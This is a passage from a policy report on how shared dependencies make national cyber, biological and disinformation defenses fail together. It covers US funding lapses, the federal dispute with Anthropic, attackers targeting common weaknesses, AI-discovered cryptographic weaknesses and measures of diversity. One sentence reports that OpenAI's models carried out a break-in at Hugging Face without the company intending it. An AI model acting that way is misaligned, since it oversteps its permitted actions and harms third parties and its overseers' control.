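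US offices that tracked foreign propaganda closed in quick succession. Congress let the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire in December 2024, before Trump took office, after Republicans accused it of helping to silence conservatives. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, citing more pressing priorities and the risk of abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the center's successor in April, saying it had spent public money censoring Americans. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would cut her office by more than 40% and close its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which she called redundant. Supporters of the offices say their job was to expose foreign campaigns, and that platforms and newsrooms, which lack access to secret intelligence, cannot replace them.

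### Which changes had the same origin?

The table lists the main changes in order. The last column is partly a judgment, since officials often gave several reasons.

| Date | Change | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Global Engagement Center expires | Dispute over speech |
| February 2025 | FBI disbands influence task force | Dispute over speech |
| April 2025 | State Department closes the center's successor | Dispute over speech |
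| April 2025 | CDC layoffs | Government-wide staff cuts |
| By June 2025 | CISA loses about 1,000 people | Staff cuts, dispute over speech |
| August 2025 | Health department cancels mRNA projects | Kennedy's view of the vaccines |
| August 2025 | Intelligence office announces cuts | Staff cuts, dispute over speech |
| September 30, 2025 | Federal money for the state and local center ends | CISA's decision |
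| October 1, 2025 | Information-sharing law lapses | Budget deadlock, dispute over speech |
| February 14, 2026 | Homeland Security funding lapses | Dispute over immigration |
| February 27, 2026 | Agencies ordered off Anthropic's models | Dispute over military use of AI |

The argument about government and speech contributed to six of the eleven changes and weakened defenses against both cyberattacks and propaganda. Government-wide staff cuts affected CISA, the CDC and the intelligence office. The separate dispute over immigration sent home most of a workforce that had already shrunk.

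The 2024 election was in a loose sense a cause of nearly all these choices, since one administration made most of them, but that explanation is too broad to be useful. Voters are entitled to change what their government does, and funding should not be designed to prevent that. It can still be designed so that a dispute over one program doesn't harm others.

### The order to drop Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually meant for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon argued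 that the military must be able to use technology "for all lawful purposes" and that a vendor must not restrict a critical capability (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*).

The Treasury, State and Health departments confirmed within days that they would comply with the directive. According to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*, the government's central purchasing agency also removed Anthropic from its marketplace, which made it harder for other departments to buy the company's models.

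Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, a federal judge in California permanently barred the administration from enforcing the rules that cut the company off, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that the judge, Rita Lin, accepted the Pentagon's right to choose its vendors but found that the broader measures were retaliation for the company's public criticism.

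A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

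In practice, parts of the government have kept using the company's models. FedScoop cites reports that agencies were working with Mythos, the company's most powerful model, and that one agency was using it to audit government code. The export controls the government placed on Mythos in June lasted only a few weeks.

Nobody has shown that the February order stopped a defense from working. The State Department's known purchase from Anthropic that month was worth $18,960, and health officials could still use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The order was easy to obey because there were several suppliers. But banning one also makes agencies more likely to rely on the same supplier. If three agencies each choose one of three suppliers at random, the chance that all three choose the same one is 1 in 9. With one supplier banned, it rises to 1 in 4.

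### A year without a budget in Germany

Defenses can continue during a budget deadlock, as they did in Germany. The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and parliament did not pass the 2025 budget until September 2025. In the meantime, Article 111 of the constitution let the government keep paying for existing institutions and legal commitments. The federal cybersecurity office and the Robert Koch Institute, which monitors infectious diseases, therefore stayed open, although most new programs had to wait.

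Germany also made one decision that could strengthen several defenses. In March 2025 its parliament exempted much of the country's spending on the military, civil protection, intelligence and cybersecurity from the constitutional limit on borrowing. The exemption does not cover routine disease surveillance, so cyber and biological defenses may now grow at different rates.

### Funding that breaks the link

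A rule like Germany's prevents lapses but not deliberate cuts. Multi-year funding also helps with lapses, especially if programs come up for renewal in different years. Suppose Congress misses its deadline 1 year in 10. Three defenses with annual funding would all lapse together about once a decade. With three-year funding and staggered renewals, one of the three would lapse about once a decade, and they would never all lapse together. FEMA's disaster fund similarly does not expire at the end of the year, so the agency could draw on it during the 2026 lapse, while CISA, in the same department, sent most of its staff home.

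An administration can still cancel projects that are already funded, as Kennedy did with the vaccines. Charging fees protects a program from cuts by Congress or the president, but the customers least able to pay may drop out. For the state and local center, these are probably small towns, which also have the fewest security staff.

States can run their own defenses if they control the funding. In March 2025 the federal health department canceled about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, much of which state and local health departments were using for disease monitoring and other work. States that sued won a court order restoring their share.

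International bodies spread the risk of funding cuts across governments if no single government contributes too much. The United States had been the World Health Organization's largest funder, and after it announced its withdrawal, the organization cut its planned 2026–27 budget by about a fifth. That budget funds all the organization's programs, including outbreak warnings for countries that had no part in the US decision.

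Protecting a program's funding also takes away one way for legislators to end it if it does not work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which wants CISA to have more resources, notes that auditors told the agency in 2021 to check whether its support for communications companies was effective. Five years later, that recommendation was still open.

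## What changes when an attacker looks for the shared weakness?

Most of the failures described so far disabled several defenses by accident, but an attacker can study a set of defenses, find what they share and target it. The beta factor (β) usually comes from accident records, so it tends to understate the risk from a deliberate attack.

### Why accident records understate the risk

In the earlier hospital example, three defenses each miss 5% of malicious emails, a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, and about 0.51% of the emails get past all three. Suppose the shared cause is a flaw in how all three read one type of file, and 1 attack in 200 happens to use that type. An attacker who discovers the flaw will send only that type, and every attack will succeed.

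If one attack in five comes from someone who knows about the flaw, all three defenses fail together about 20% of the time, 40 times as often as before. β rises from 0.1 to about 0.85, although the defenses have not changed.

A formula in Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, separates what depends on the defenses from what depends on the attackers. For two detectors, A and B,

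P(both miss) = Σ P(x) · θ_A(x) · θ_B(x)

where P(x) is the chance that the next attack is of type x, and θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that each detector misses it. The detectors' makers determine the θ values, but attackers determine P(x). A β from last year's records combines the two, so it holds only while attackers keep making the same choices.

Suppose 95% of attacks are of a common type and 5% are of a rare type. A typical detector misses 2% of the common attacks and 40% of the rare ones. An unusual detector misses 40% of the common attacks and 2% of the rare ones. The table shows how often both detectors in a pair miss the same attack, assuming their misses are independent within each type.

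| Pair | Usual mix of attacks | Rare attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Two typical detectors | 0.84% | 16% |
| One typical, one unusual | 0.80% | 0.80% |

With the usual mix of attacks, the pairs are about equally good. Judged alone, the unusual detector looks much worse than a typical one, missing 38% of all attacks instead of 3.9%. A buyer who bought the two top-ranked products would get two typical detectors, and an attacker who noticed could get through 20 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors by category of attack instead of by their average.

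### One shared target or three separate ones

Littlewood and Strigini also describe an attacker who wants to break into all the servers behind one service. If each server has its own strong password, guessing all of them multiplies the work by the number of servers. But if every server has the same defect, an attacker who finds it in one can break into the others with almost no extra work.

Suppose an attacker has time for either one attempt on a supplier that three defenses share or one attempt on each defense separately. Each separate attempt has a 50% chance of success, independent of the others. The table shows how likely the attempt on the supplier must be to succeed for it to be the better choice.

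| Attacker's aim | Break-even chance for the shared supplier |
|---|---|
| Get past all three defenses to reach one system | 12.5% |
| Do the most harm, at $10 billion per defense plus $30 billion if all three fail | 31% |
| Do the most harm, at $10 billion per defense with nothing extra | 50% |

When the three defenses are layers around one system, a shared supplier that repels seven in eight attempts is as good a target as the defenses themselves if each repels half. When the defenses guard against different threats, the supplier has to be easier to break into to be as good a target, and how much easier depends on the extra harm from simultaneous failures.

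The more customers a supplier has, the more effort an attacker can justify spending on it. If breaking into one customer takes ten weeks, an attacker who wants to reach all 1,000 customers of a supplier would save time by attacking the supplier instead, as long as that took less than 10,000 weeks. Few attackers want that many victims. The SolarWinds intruders, for instance, broke further into fewer than 1% of the customers who had installed their backdoor.

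Attackers also have reasons to avoid a shared target. Large suppliers can usually afford better security, and an attack on thousands of organizations is likely to attract attention sooner than an attack on one. Once defenders know about a shared flaw, they can all start repairing it. A spy who wants to read one ministry's email for years may do better to attack that ministry alone.

### Can an attack have a probability?

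Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities apply to attacks, though some security specialists disagree because attacks are deliberate. The attacker may know exactly what will happen next, but the defender does not, and a probability can express the defender's uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the estimates are often poor. Vandalism by large crowds leaves enough data for forecasts, but they consider statistical extrapolation "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments.

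Other critics accept probabilities but object to fixed ones. In 2008 a National Research Council committee reviewed the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment, in which experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use. The committee wanted the government to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who respond to defenses. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued the same year that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence can give misleading rankings, because the threat depends partly on how vulnerable each target is.

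A government can combine these views by estimating how likely an attacker is to have the skill and motive for an attack, then assuming that such an attacker would choose the weakest route. It should revise its estimate whenever it strengthens one of the routes.

### Three attacks and their side effects

On June 27, 2017, attackers spread destructive malware, later known as NotPetya, through updates to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. The malware disrupted banks, ministries and power companies in Ukraine, and staff at the Chernobyl nuclear site had to measure radiation by hand. It also spread through the networks of multinational companies, and the White House estimated total damage at about $10 billion.

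The attackers evidently chose a program that much of the Ukrainian economy used. The harm elsewhere was probably accidental, although they did little to prevent it. The cyberattack interrupted vaccine production at the American drugmaker Merck, which made up for the loss by borrowing doses of its human papillomavirus vaccine from a US government stockpile.

The shipping company Maersk had about 150 synchronized copies of the server data that controlled access to its network, and the malware wiped every copy it could reach. One copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack.

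On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian ground forces invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet service that Ukraine's military used. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Montgomery (2026), a retired US admiral who testified for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls it one of the first volleys of the war. The timing leaves little doubt that the attackers coordinated it with the invasion. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines, though the attackers probably did not plan this and the turbines kept generating power.

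Its military effect is less clear. A Ukrainian official first described a huge loss of communications, but later said that the army mainly used landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup. If so, the landlines prevented much of the damage because they were an independent channel.

In May 2021 criminals encrypted computers at Ireland's national health service, which then shut down all its systems to contain the attack. Hospitals returned to paper records and canceled many appointments. Doctors could not refer patients for COVID-19 tests electronically, and officials had trouble producing case figures. The vaccination program mostly continued because its main systems ran separately. The criminals provided a decryption key within a week without receiving a ransom, but the health service took about four months to recover.

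The gang wanted money, and there is no evidence that it meant to help the virus spread. It therefore attacked during the pandemic by accident or, at most, out of opportunism, because a health service under pressure may have looked more likely to pay. The technicians who rebuilt the health service's computers were also supporting the pandemic response.

### Timing and order

An attacker can create a compound crisis without causing the first incident. In the earlier example of a team of 20, incidents start at random, and a second one overlaps with the first about 14% of the time. An attacker can raise that to 100% by waiting for an incident, which takes three months on average, and striking during it. If the team had four more people, it could handle two incidents at once, and the attacker would have to wait for two to overlap, which happens about once every 21 months.

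The order of events also matters, because an outage does much more damage before officials correct a false message than after. Suppose 1,000 people have seen a false message about a disease outbreak, and the number doubles every hour. A health agency that publishes a correction two hours later has 4,000 people to reach. If an outage takes down the agency's email and website for ten hours, it has about a million. A partial outage that silences officials but leaves social networks working is more dangerous than a complete loss of communications, which would stop the false message too.

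Officials and experts have warned about combinations like these. According to Montgomery, China has placed hidden access in American transport, energy and water networks in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon. The testimony cites senior intelligence officials who believe China would use this access in a future crisis to disrupt military logistics, cause panic and slow the government's response. China denies involvement, and the intruders have not yet used the access for sabotage.

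Attackers can also make recovery harder. An accidental failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 affected banks, airlines and phone companies for less than a day. Montgomery argues that sabotage would have caused a longer and worse disruption. That is plausible, because a saboteur could also damage the backups and repair tools, but Montgomery's testimony gives no estimate of how much longer the disruption would have been. A separate site nearby also protects less against an enemy than against a fire, as the drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf showed.

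### A dependency that no change of vendor removes

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and lets anyone check who signed a file. Products from different vendors have to follow the same public standards to communicate, so a hospital that changes its email provider usually keeps the same cryptography.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so even correctly written software has them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and have restricted access to the findings. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices had said that recent AI advances posed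 no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

Neither statement names the affected methods. After being briefed on the findings, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In separate guidance, the NSA tells operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, some of which websites use widely (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

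If attackers could forge digital signatures, they could make a malicious software update, a false laboratory report and a fake government announcement all look genuine. The SolarWinds intruders had to break into the company's systems so that it would sign their backdoor, but a forger could skip that step. The companies have not disclosed whether the new weaknesses could make forgery possible. Attackers who can break encryption could also read messages they copied earlier. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a hospital that changes its encryption in 2027 cannot protect files that someone copied in 2026.

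The remedy is to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist future quantum computers. The newly disclosed weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which NIST (2026) urges organizations to adopt much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the federal deadline was moved this year from 2035 to 2030. Some equipment cannot be updated and will need replacing. Otto quotes a security executive who expects critical infrastructure operators and other organizations short of money and staff to have the most difficulty.

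The move to post-quantum cryptography will create another shared dependency. Two of the main new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the difficulty of problems about module lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new method for attacking some of these problems with a quantum computer. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by outside cryptographers, the method in practice needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also found that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

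CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the current systems with far fewer resources. It expects the new attack to improve, and encourages organizations to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics and to design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also wants standards bodies to approve more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

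Suppose each of two cryptographic schemes has a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and an attacker must break both to read a message. The chance that both fail is 0.25% if they are independent, and about 0.7% if a tenth of each scheme's risk is shared. Some shared risk is likely, because the same AI models can search for flaws in both. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one model helped find improved attacks on two quite different designs. One was HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected systems in use.

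### Do attackers manage this much coordination?

An attacker who finds a shared weakness or waits for a crisis needs to carry out only one attack, rather than coordinate several. NotPetya interrupted vaccine production and the Irish attack disrupted COVID-19 testing without any such coordination. Attackers rarely coordinate several attacks successfully, and there is no known case of someone deliberately combining a cyberattack, a biological attack and a disinformation campaign. Of the three attacks above, only the satellite attack was clearly timed to coincide with another operation, and its military effect is disputed.

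AI may also make coordination easier. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the signatories expect AI models to carry out more attacks and more complicated ones. Many of these companies sell AI or security products, and their forecast is not evidence that anyone will combine different kinds of attack. The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence that a complicated attack no longer needs a human planner, since OpenAI's models carried it out without the company intending it.

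Even rare planned combinations could add more to the expected loss than coincidences do. In the earlier example, where the joint failure of two defenses causes $30 billion of extra harm, coincidences add only $3 million a year. A planned combination that succeeded once in 1,000 years would add $30 million a year, still far less than the $200 million a year from the two defenses' separate failures. To match the $200 million, planned combinations would have to succeed about once in 150 years, or the harm from simultaneous failures would have to be several times larger.

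## How can the diversity of a set of defenses be measured?

Many remedies for shared weaknesses add something different, such as a second cloud provider, a list of software flaws with its own numbering or a cipher based on other mathematics. To choose among them, a government needs to judge how much difference each would add. Several of the best-developed measures of diversity come from ecologists, who face a similar problem when they compare the wildlife of two forests.

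### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found that fields from ecology to energy policy use "diversity" to mean some combination of three properties. Variety is the number of categories, such as how many vendors sell malware detectors to a country's hospitals. Balance is how evenly the hospitals are spread across those vendors. Disparity is how much the vendors' products differ from one another. Increasing any of the three raises diversity if the other two stay the same, but measuring only one can mislead.

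Suppose five vendors serve the hospitals, but one has 96% of the market and the others have 1% each. Variety is five, yet a fault at the main vendor would affect almost every hospital. Balance doesn't depend on the number of vendors. Two vendors with half the market each are perfectly balanced, and so are ten with a tenth each, but a fault at one vendor would affect 50% of hospitals in the first case and 10% in the second.

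Neither property reflects how different the products are from one another (their disparity). In Stirling's example, a community of twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. But disparity alone ignores how much of each thing there is. An electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources might reasonably count as less diverse than one that relies equally on three more similar sources.

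### Stirling's index

Stirling combines the three properties in one formula:

Δ = Σ d_ij^a · (p_i p_j)^b

p_i and p_j are the market shares of vendors i and j, and d_ij is the disparity between them, from 0 for identical products to 1 for wholly different ones. The sum runs over all pairs of different vendors. Stirling's exponents α and β are written here as a and b to avoid confusion with the beta factor. In the usual form both exponents are 1, so each pair contributes its disparity times the product of the two vendors' shares.

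If three vendors each have a third of the market, the product of any two shares is 1/9, and there are six pairs when each is counted in both directions. If the products are wholly different (a disparity of 1), the index is 6/9, or 0.67. If every disparity is only 0.2, it is 0.13. Stirling counts each pair once, which halves both figures, so anyone comparing published values has to check which convention they follow. When pairs are counted in both directions, the index is the average disparity between the detectors of two hospitals chosen at random, with 0 for hospitals that use the same vendor.

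The formula is consistent with Stirling's judgment about electricity. Three completely different sources with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% have an index of about 0.19, while three sources with equal shares and pairwise disparities of 0.5 have an index of 0.33.

Setting a to 0 removes disparity from the formula, and setting b to 0 removes the shares. Stirling measures balance with a = 0 and b = 1, but this variant also responds to variety. Two vendors with equal shares score 0.5 and ten score 0.9, although both markets are perfectly balanced. Leydesdorff (2018) objects that the index therefore never separates balance from variety. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* proposes measuring balance with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, and variety on its own scale.

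Disparity scores do not always affect the conclusion. *Can Technology Life-Cycles Be Indicated by Diversity in Patent Classifications?* (2014) applied the index to 419 American patents on one type of solar cell. The index rose and fell in cycles because the shares changed, and including disparity only dampened the pattern. Calculating the index with and without disparity quickly shows whether the scores matter.

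### Converting the index into a number of vendors

An index of 0.13 is hard to interpret. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, instead ask how many equally common and wholly different species would be as diverse as the community under study. Their formula uses similarity, Z_ij, which in this example is 1 minus the disparity:

D = (Σ p_i · (Zp)_i^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

The term (Zp)_i is the average similarity between vendor i and the vendor of a randomly chosen hospital. The number q sets how much weight common vendors receive compared with rare ones. At q = 2 the formula becomes

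D = 1 / (1 − Δ)

where Δ is Stirling's index with both exponents at 1 and each pair counted in both directions. Three wholly different vendors with equal shares count as 3. With disparities of 0.2, they count as 1/(1 − 0.133), or about 1.15. A country that signed three contracts would have little more diversity than one that signed a single contract.

This measure is also less sensitive to arbitrary choices about how to divide species or products into categories. Leinster and Cobbold take three species with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, then reclassify the largest as two species of 30% each. At the highest value of q, where only the most typical species counts, the effective number doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if the new species are treated as wholly different. If their similarity is 0.9, it rises only to about 1.75. The same correction would apply if a company sold nearly the same detector under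 two brands.

For n vendors with equal shares and the same similarity s between every pair, the formula at q = 2 simplifies to n/(1 + (n − 1)s). This is the same as the correlation-based effective number, with similarity in place of the correlation between errors. But the correlation comes from observed errors, while an analyst usually assigns the similarity, so interpreting 1.15 as the number of independent vendors requires assuming that products that are 80% similar have failures with a correlation of 0.8.

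### Measuring one layer at a time

A country's defenses can differ in one respect and be identical in another. The table describes an imaginary portfolio in which a malware detector, a DNA-order screen and a deepfake detector have equal shares. On each layer, two defenses have a disparity of 0 if they share a supplier and 1 otherwise. The last column is the effective number at q = 2.

| Layer | Malware detector | DNA-order screen | Deepfake detector | Effective number |
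|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Company A | Company B | Company C | 3 |
| Cloud | Provider X | Provider Y | Provider X | 1.8 |
| Power | National grid | National grid | National grid | 1 |
| Data | Threat feeds | Sequence databases | Image collections | 3 |
| Staff | Contractor M | Contractor M | Own team | 1.8 |

Judged by vendor alone, the portfolio is as diverse as three defenses can be. Averaging each pair's disparity across the five layers gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and an overall effective number of 1.8. But all three defenses depend on one electricity grid, and averaging obscures this by letting a difference in data offset shared electricity. A defense needs all five layers to work, so separate data sources don't help in a blackout that outlasts the backup power.

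The five separate numbers are therefore more useful than their average, although the lowest is not always the most urgent to improve. Suppose a blackout outlasts the backup power once in 50 years, while provider X has a serious outage every two years. Moving one defense off provider X would prevent 25 times as many joint failures as adding a second power supply, though each prevented failure would have affected two defenses instead of three.

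### Who sets the disparity scores?

Most products have no agreed scale of difference. Stirling suggests rating each option on a list of attributes, weighting the attributes and calculating the distance between options from the weighted ratings. Stirling's illustrative data for British electricity cover 29 options, from existing coal plants to rooftop solar panels, rated on 20 attributes. Centralization has a weight of 48, reliance on fossil fuel 24 and the use of water-turbine engineering 6. Someone who cared more about imported fuel than centralized plants would choose other weights and could rank the same systems differently. Stirling accepts this and offers the formula as a way to explore different viewpoints, not as a definitive measurement.

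The next table shows how much the result for three equal vendors depends on the score.

| Disparity between each pair | Stirling's index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 |

For three vendors with equal shares, raising the disparity between every pair from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.15 to the effective number, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.86. A small disagreement between assessors therefore matters most when products look very different. It can also change which set of vendors is chosen. Two wholly different vendors with equal shares have an effective number of 2, and the three vendors exceed that only if their disparities are above 0.75. An assessor who scored the disparities at 0.8 would choose the three, while one who scored them at 0.7 would choose the two.

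Leinster and Cobbold found a reversal of this kind in data on butterflies from an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treated all species as wholly different, the treetops were at least as diverse as the forest below. When they gave species in the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the lower forest was more diverse at all values of q above about 1. They admit that 0.5 was arbitrary, but they argue that diversity depends on which characteristics people consider important, and that leaving out similarity is an extreme assumption too. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) also makes the point that treating species as having nothing in common is a choice.

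Calculating shares also requires judgment about what to count. CrowdStrike would be a minor vendor in an index based on the number of Windows machines, but a dominant one in an index based on large American companies.

Software can score disparity automatically by converting each document or answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring the distances between the lists. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one of the three properties, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Six measures did well on all three properties with simulated data, but none did with sentences from Wikipedia. Disparity was the hardest property to capture on both kinds of data.

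The most common measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives. It is close to Stirling's index with each item treated as its own category. Its performance also depended on which program produced the embeddings, so even with automatic scoring, an analyst has to choose the program and check that it measures the right kind of difference.

### One supplier shared by all, or several shared by pairs

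A pairwise score measures how much two defenses have in common, but not which features they share. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) illustrates this with two cases, each with three industries that employ three occupations apiece. In the first case, all three industries share a single occupation. In the second, each pair of industries shares a different occupation. In both cases, any two industries share one of the five occupations they employ between them, so every pairwise index gives the same result.

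Van Dam instead measures the whole set at once, dividing the effective number of occupations in all the industries together by the average effective number within one industry. This gives about 2.08 (6.24/3) when all three industries share one occupation, and 1.89 (5.67/3) when each pair shares a different one. The second set scores lower because it contains six occupations in total, compared with seven in the first.

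This ranking can be the wrong way around for defenses. Suppose the industries are defenses and the occupations are their suppliers. Each supplier fails on 1% of occasions, independently of the others, and a defense fails if any of its three suppliers fails.

| | One supplier common to all three | Each pair shares a different supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stirling's index | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Van Dam's measure | 2.08 | 1.89 |
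| At least two defenses fail | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| All three fail | 1.0% | 0.06% |

All three defenses fail together about 17 times as often with a common supplier as with shared pairs, although van Dam's measure rates the common supplier as more diverse. Failures of at least two defenses are nearly three times as common with shared pairs. If the defenses are layers against one threat, the shared pairs are much safer. If they guard against different threats, the choice depends on how much worse three simultaneous failures are than two, which no measure of diversity includes.

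Van Dam's method is more useful for explaining why diversity has changed, because it splits it into variety times balance times disparity. In American census data, the number of industries stayed roughly constant from 1850 to 2010. The effective number of industries, which also reflects how evenly workers are spread among them, rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960. Adjusted for shared occupations, however, the effective number fell from about 10 to about 4 by 2000, because industries came to employ increasingly similar workers. A government that counted only its security vendors could likewise miss the vendors' growing reliance on one cloud provider or AI model.

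Chen and Grinfeld (2022), in *Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index*, object that van Dam's measure of balance ignores similarity, and they propose another way to split diversity into components. In the butterfly data, the lower forest is more diverse by both methods when common species receive most weight. By Chen and Grinfeld's method, this is mainly because those species are better balanced, whereas by van Dam's it is because they differ more from each other. For defenses, the first explanation would suggest spreading customers more evenly among existing vendors, and the second would suggest finding a less similar vendor.

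Van Dam also extends the method to several layers by treating each combination of features as a separate feature. The imaginary portfolio has three different vendors, so every combination of vendor, cloud, power, data and staff is different too. The combined score would be 3, the maximum, despite the shared grid.

### Does more difference mean more independent failures?

All of these measures describe what defenses are made of and how they compare, but the expected loss depends on how often the defenses fail together. Measuring joint failure can give a very different answer. Two reactor components of the same design have almost no disparity, so the similarity-sensitive formula counts them as about one component. Yet in the general reactor data, β is only about 4% for pairs tested together, so the correlation-based formula counts them as about 1.9. Similarity is a much stronger sign of joint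 failure in software than in pumps, because identical programs contain the same bugs.

Products that seem unrelated can also fail together. An assessor who scored disparity by developer would have rated the Google and Writer models in Kim and colleagues' study as very different, but when both models erred, they almost always gave the same wrong answer.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether differences in models' ordinary writing predict shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well a compression program could use one model's answer to shorten another's. This works better when the two answers have similar patterns. To remove differences due only to character frequency, they repeated the measurement on scrambled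 copies of the answers and subtracted the part that the copies explained.

The models then answered questions from ten separate benchmarks five times each. For each of the 703 pairs, Tieman and Markou calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer, relative to chance. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer mistakes. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval included zero on six. The score for shared failure, where 0 is the level expected by chance, fell from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the most different.

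This is evidence that differences on one task can predict independence on another, but the effect is modest. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation that remains after the adjustments, and even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance. The study did not test whether choosing models that write differently makes a larger group more reliable.

The choice of measure also mattered. Differences in meaning hardly predicted shared failure, with scores of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the most different. Without the scrambled copies, the relationship reversed slightly, and models whose writing differed more seemed to share more mistakes. A plausible measure of difference can therefore be misleading if it hasn't been checked against actual failures.

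The evidence that diversity prevents shared failures is stronger when systems differ in the part that failed, as when Apple and Linux computers escaped the CrowdStrike crash. It is weaker for mistakes of judgment. For instance, changing the coding tool only slightly reduced the mistakes that AI-written programs had in common.

Disparity scores are most useful for suppliers with no record of joint failures, such as a new cloud provider or power source. For detectors and AI models that can be tested on the same cases, an analyst can measure the correlation between their errors instead of inferring it from how different they look.

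## How can governments map what their defenses depend on?

To compare how diverse two sets of defenses are, a government needs a list of what each defense depends on. The United States has worked on such inventories for more than twenty years. It began by listing important places, which are easier to count than the connections between them.

### From places to functions

After September 11, 2001, federal officials asked the states to nominate critical infrastructure. The resulting database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one item, while New York entered its subway stations separately. Congress then ordered a shorter, classified list of the most important assets, which had 1,404 entries in May 2021.

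Even a carefully chosen list of places can miss common causes. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) gives the example of large transformers on the electricity grid. Losing one may do too little harm to put it on the list. But if many transformers share a flaw, an attacker could disable them together and affect a whole region, a risk that officials will miss if they judge each transformer separately.

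In 2019 CISA, the US cyber agency, published a list of 55 national critical functions. These are government and business activities whose disruption would badly damage the country's security, economy or public health. The list has four groups: "connect" (9 functions, such as routing internet traffic), "distribute" (9, such as transmitting electricity), "manage" (24, such as providing medical care) and "supply" (13, such as supplying water).

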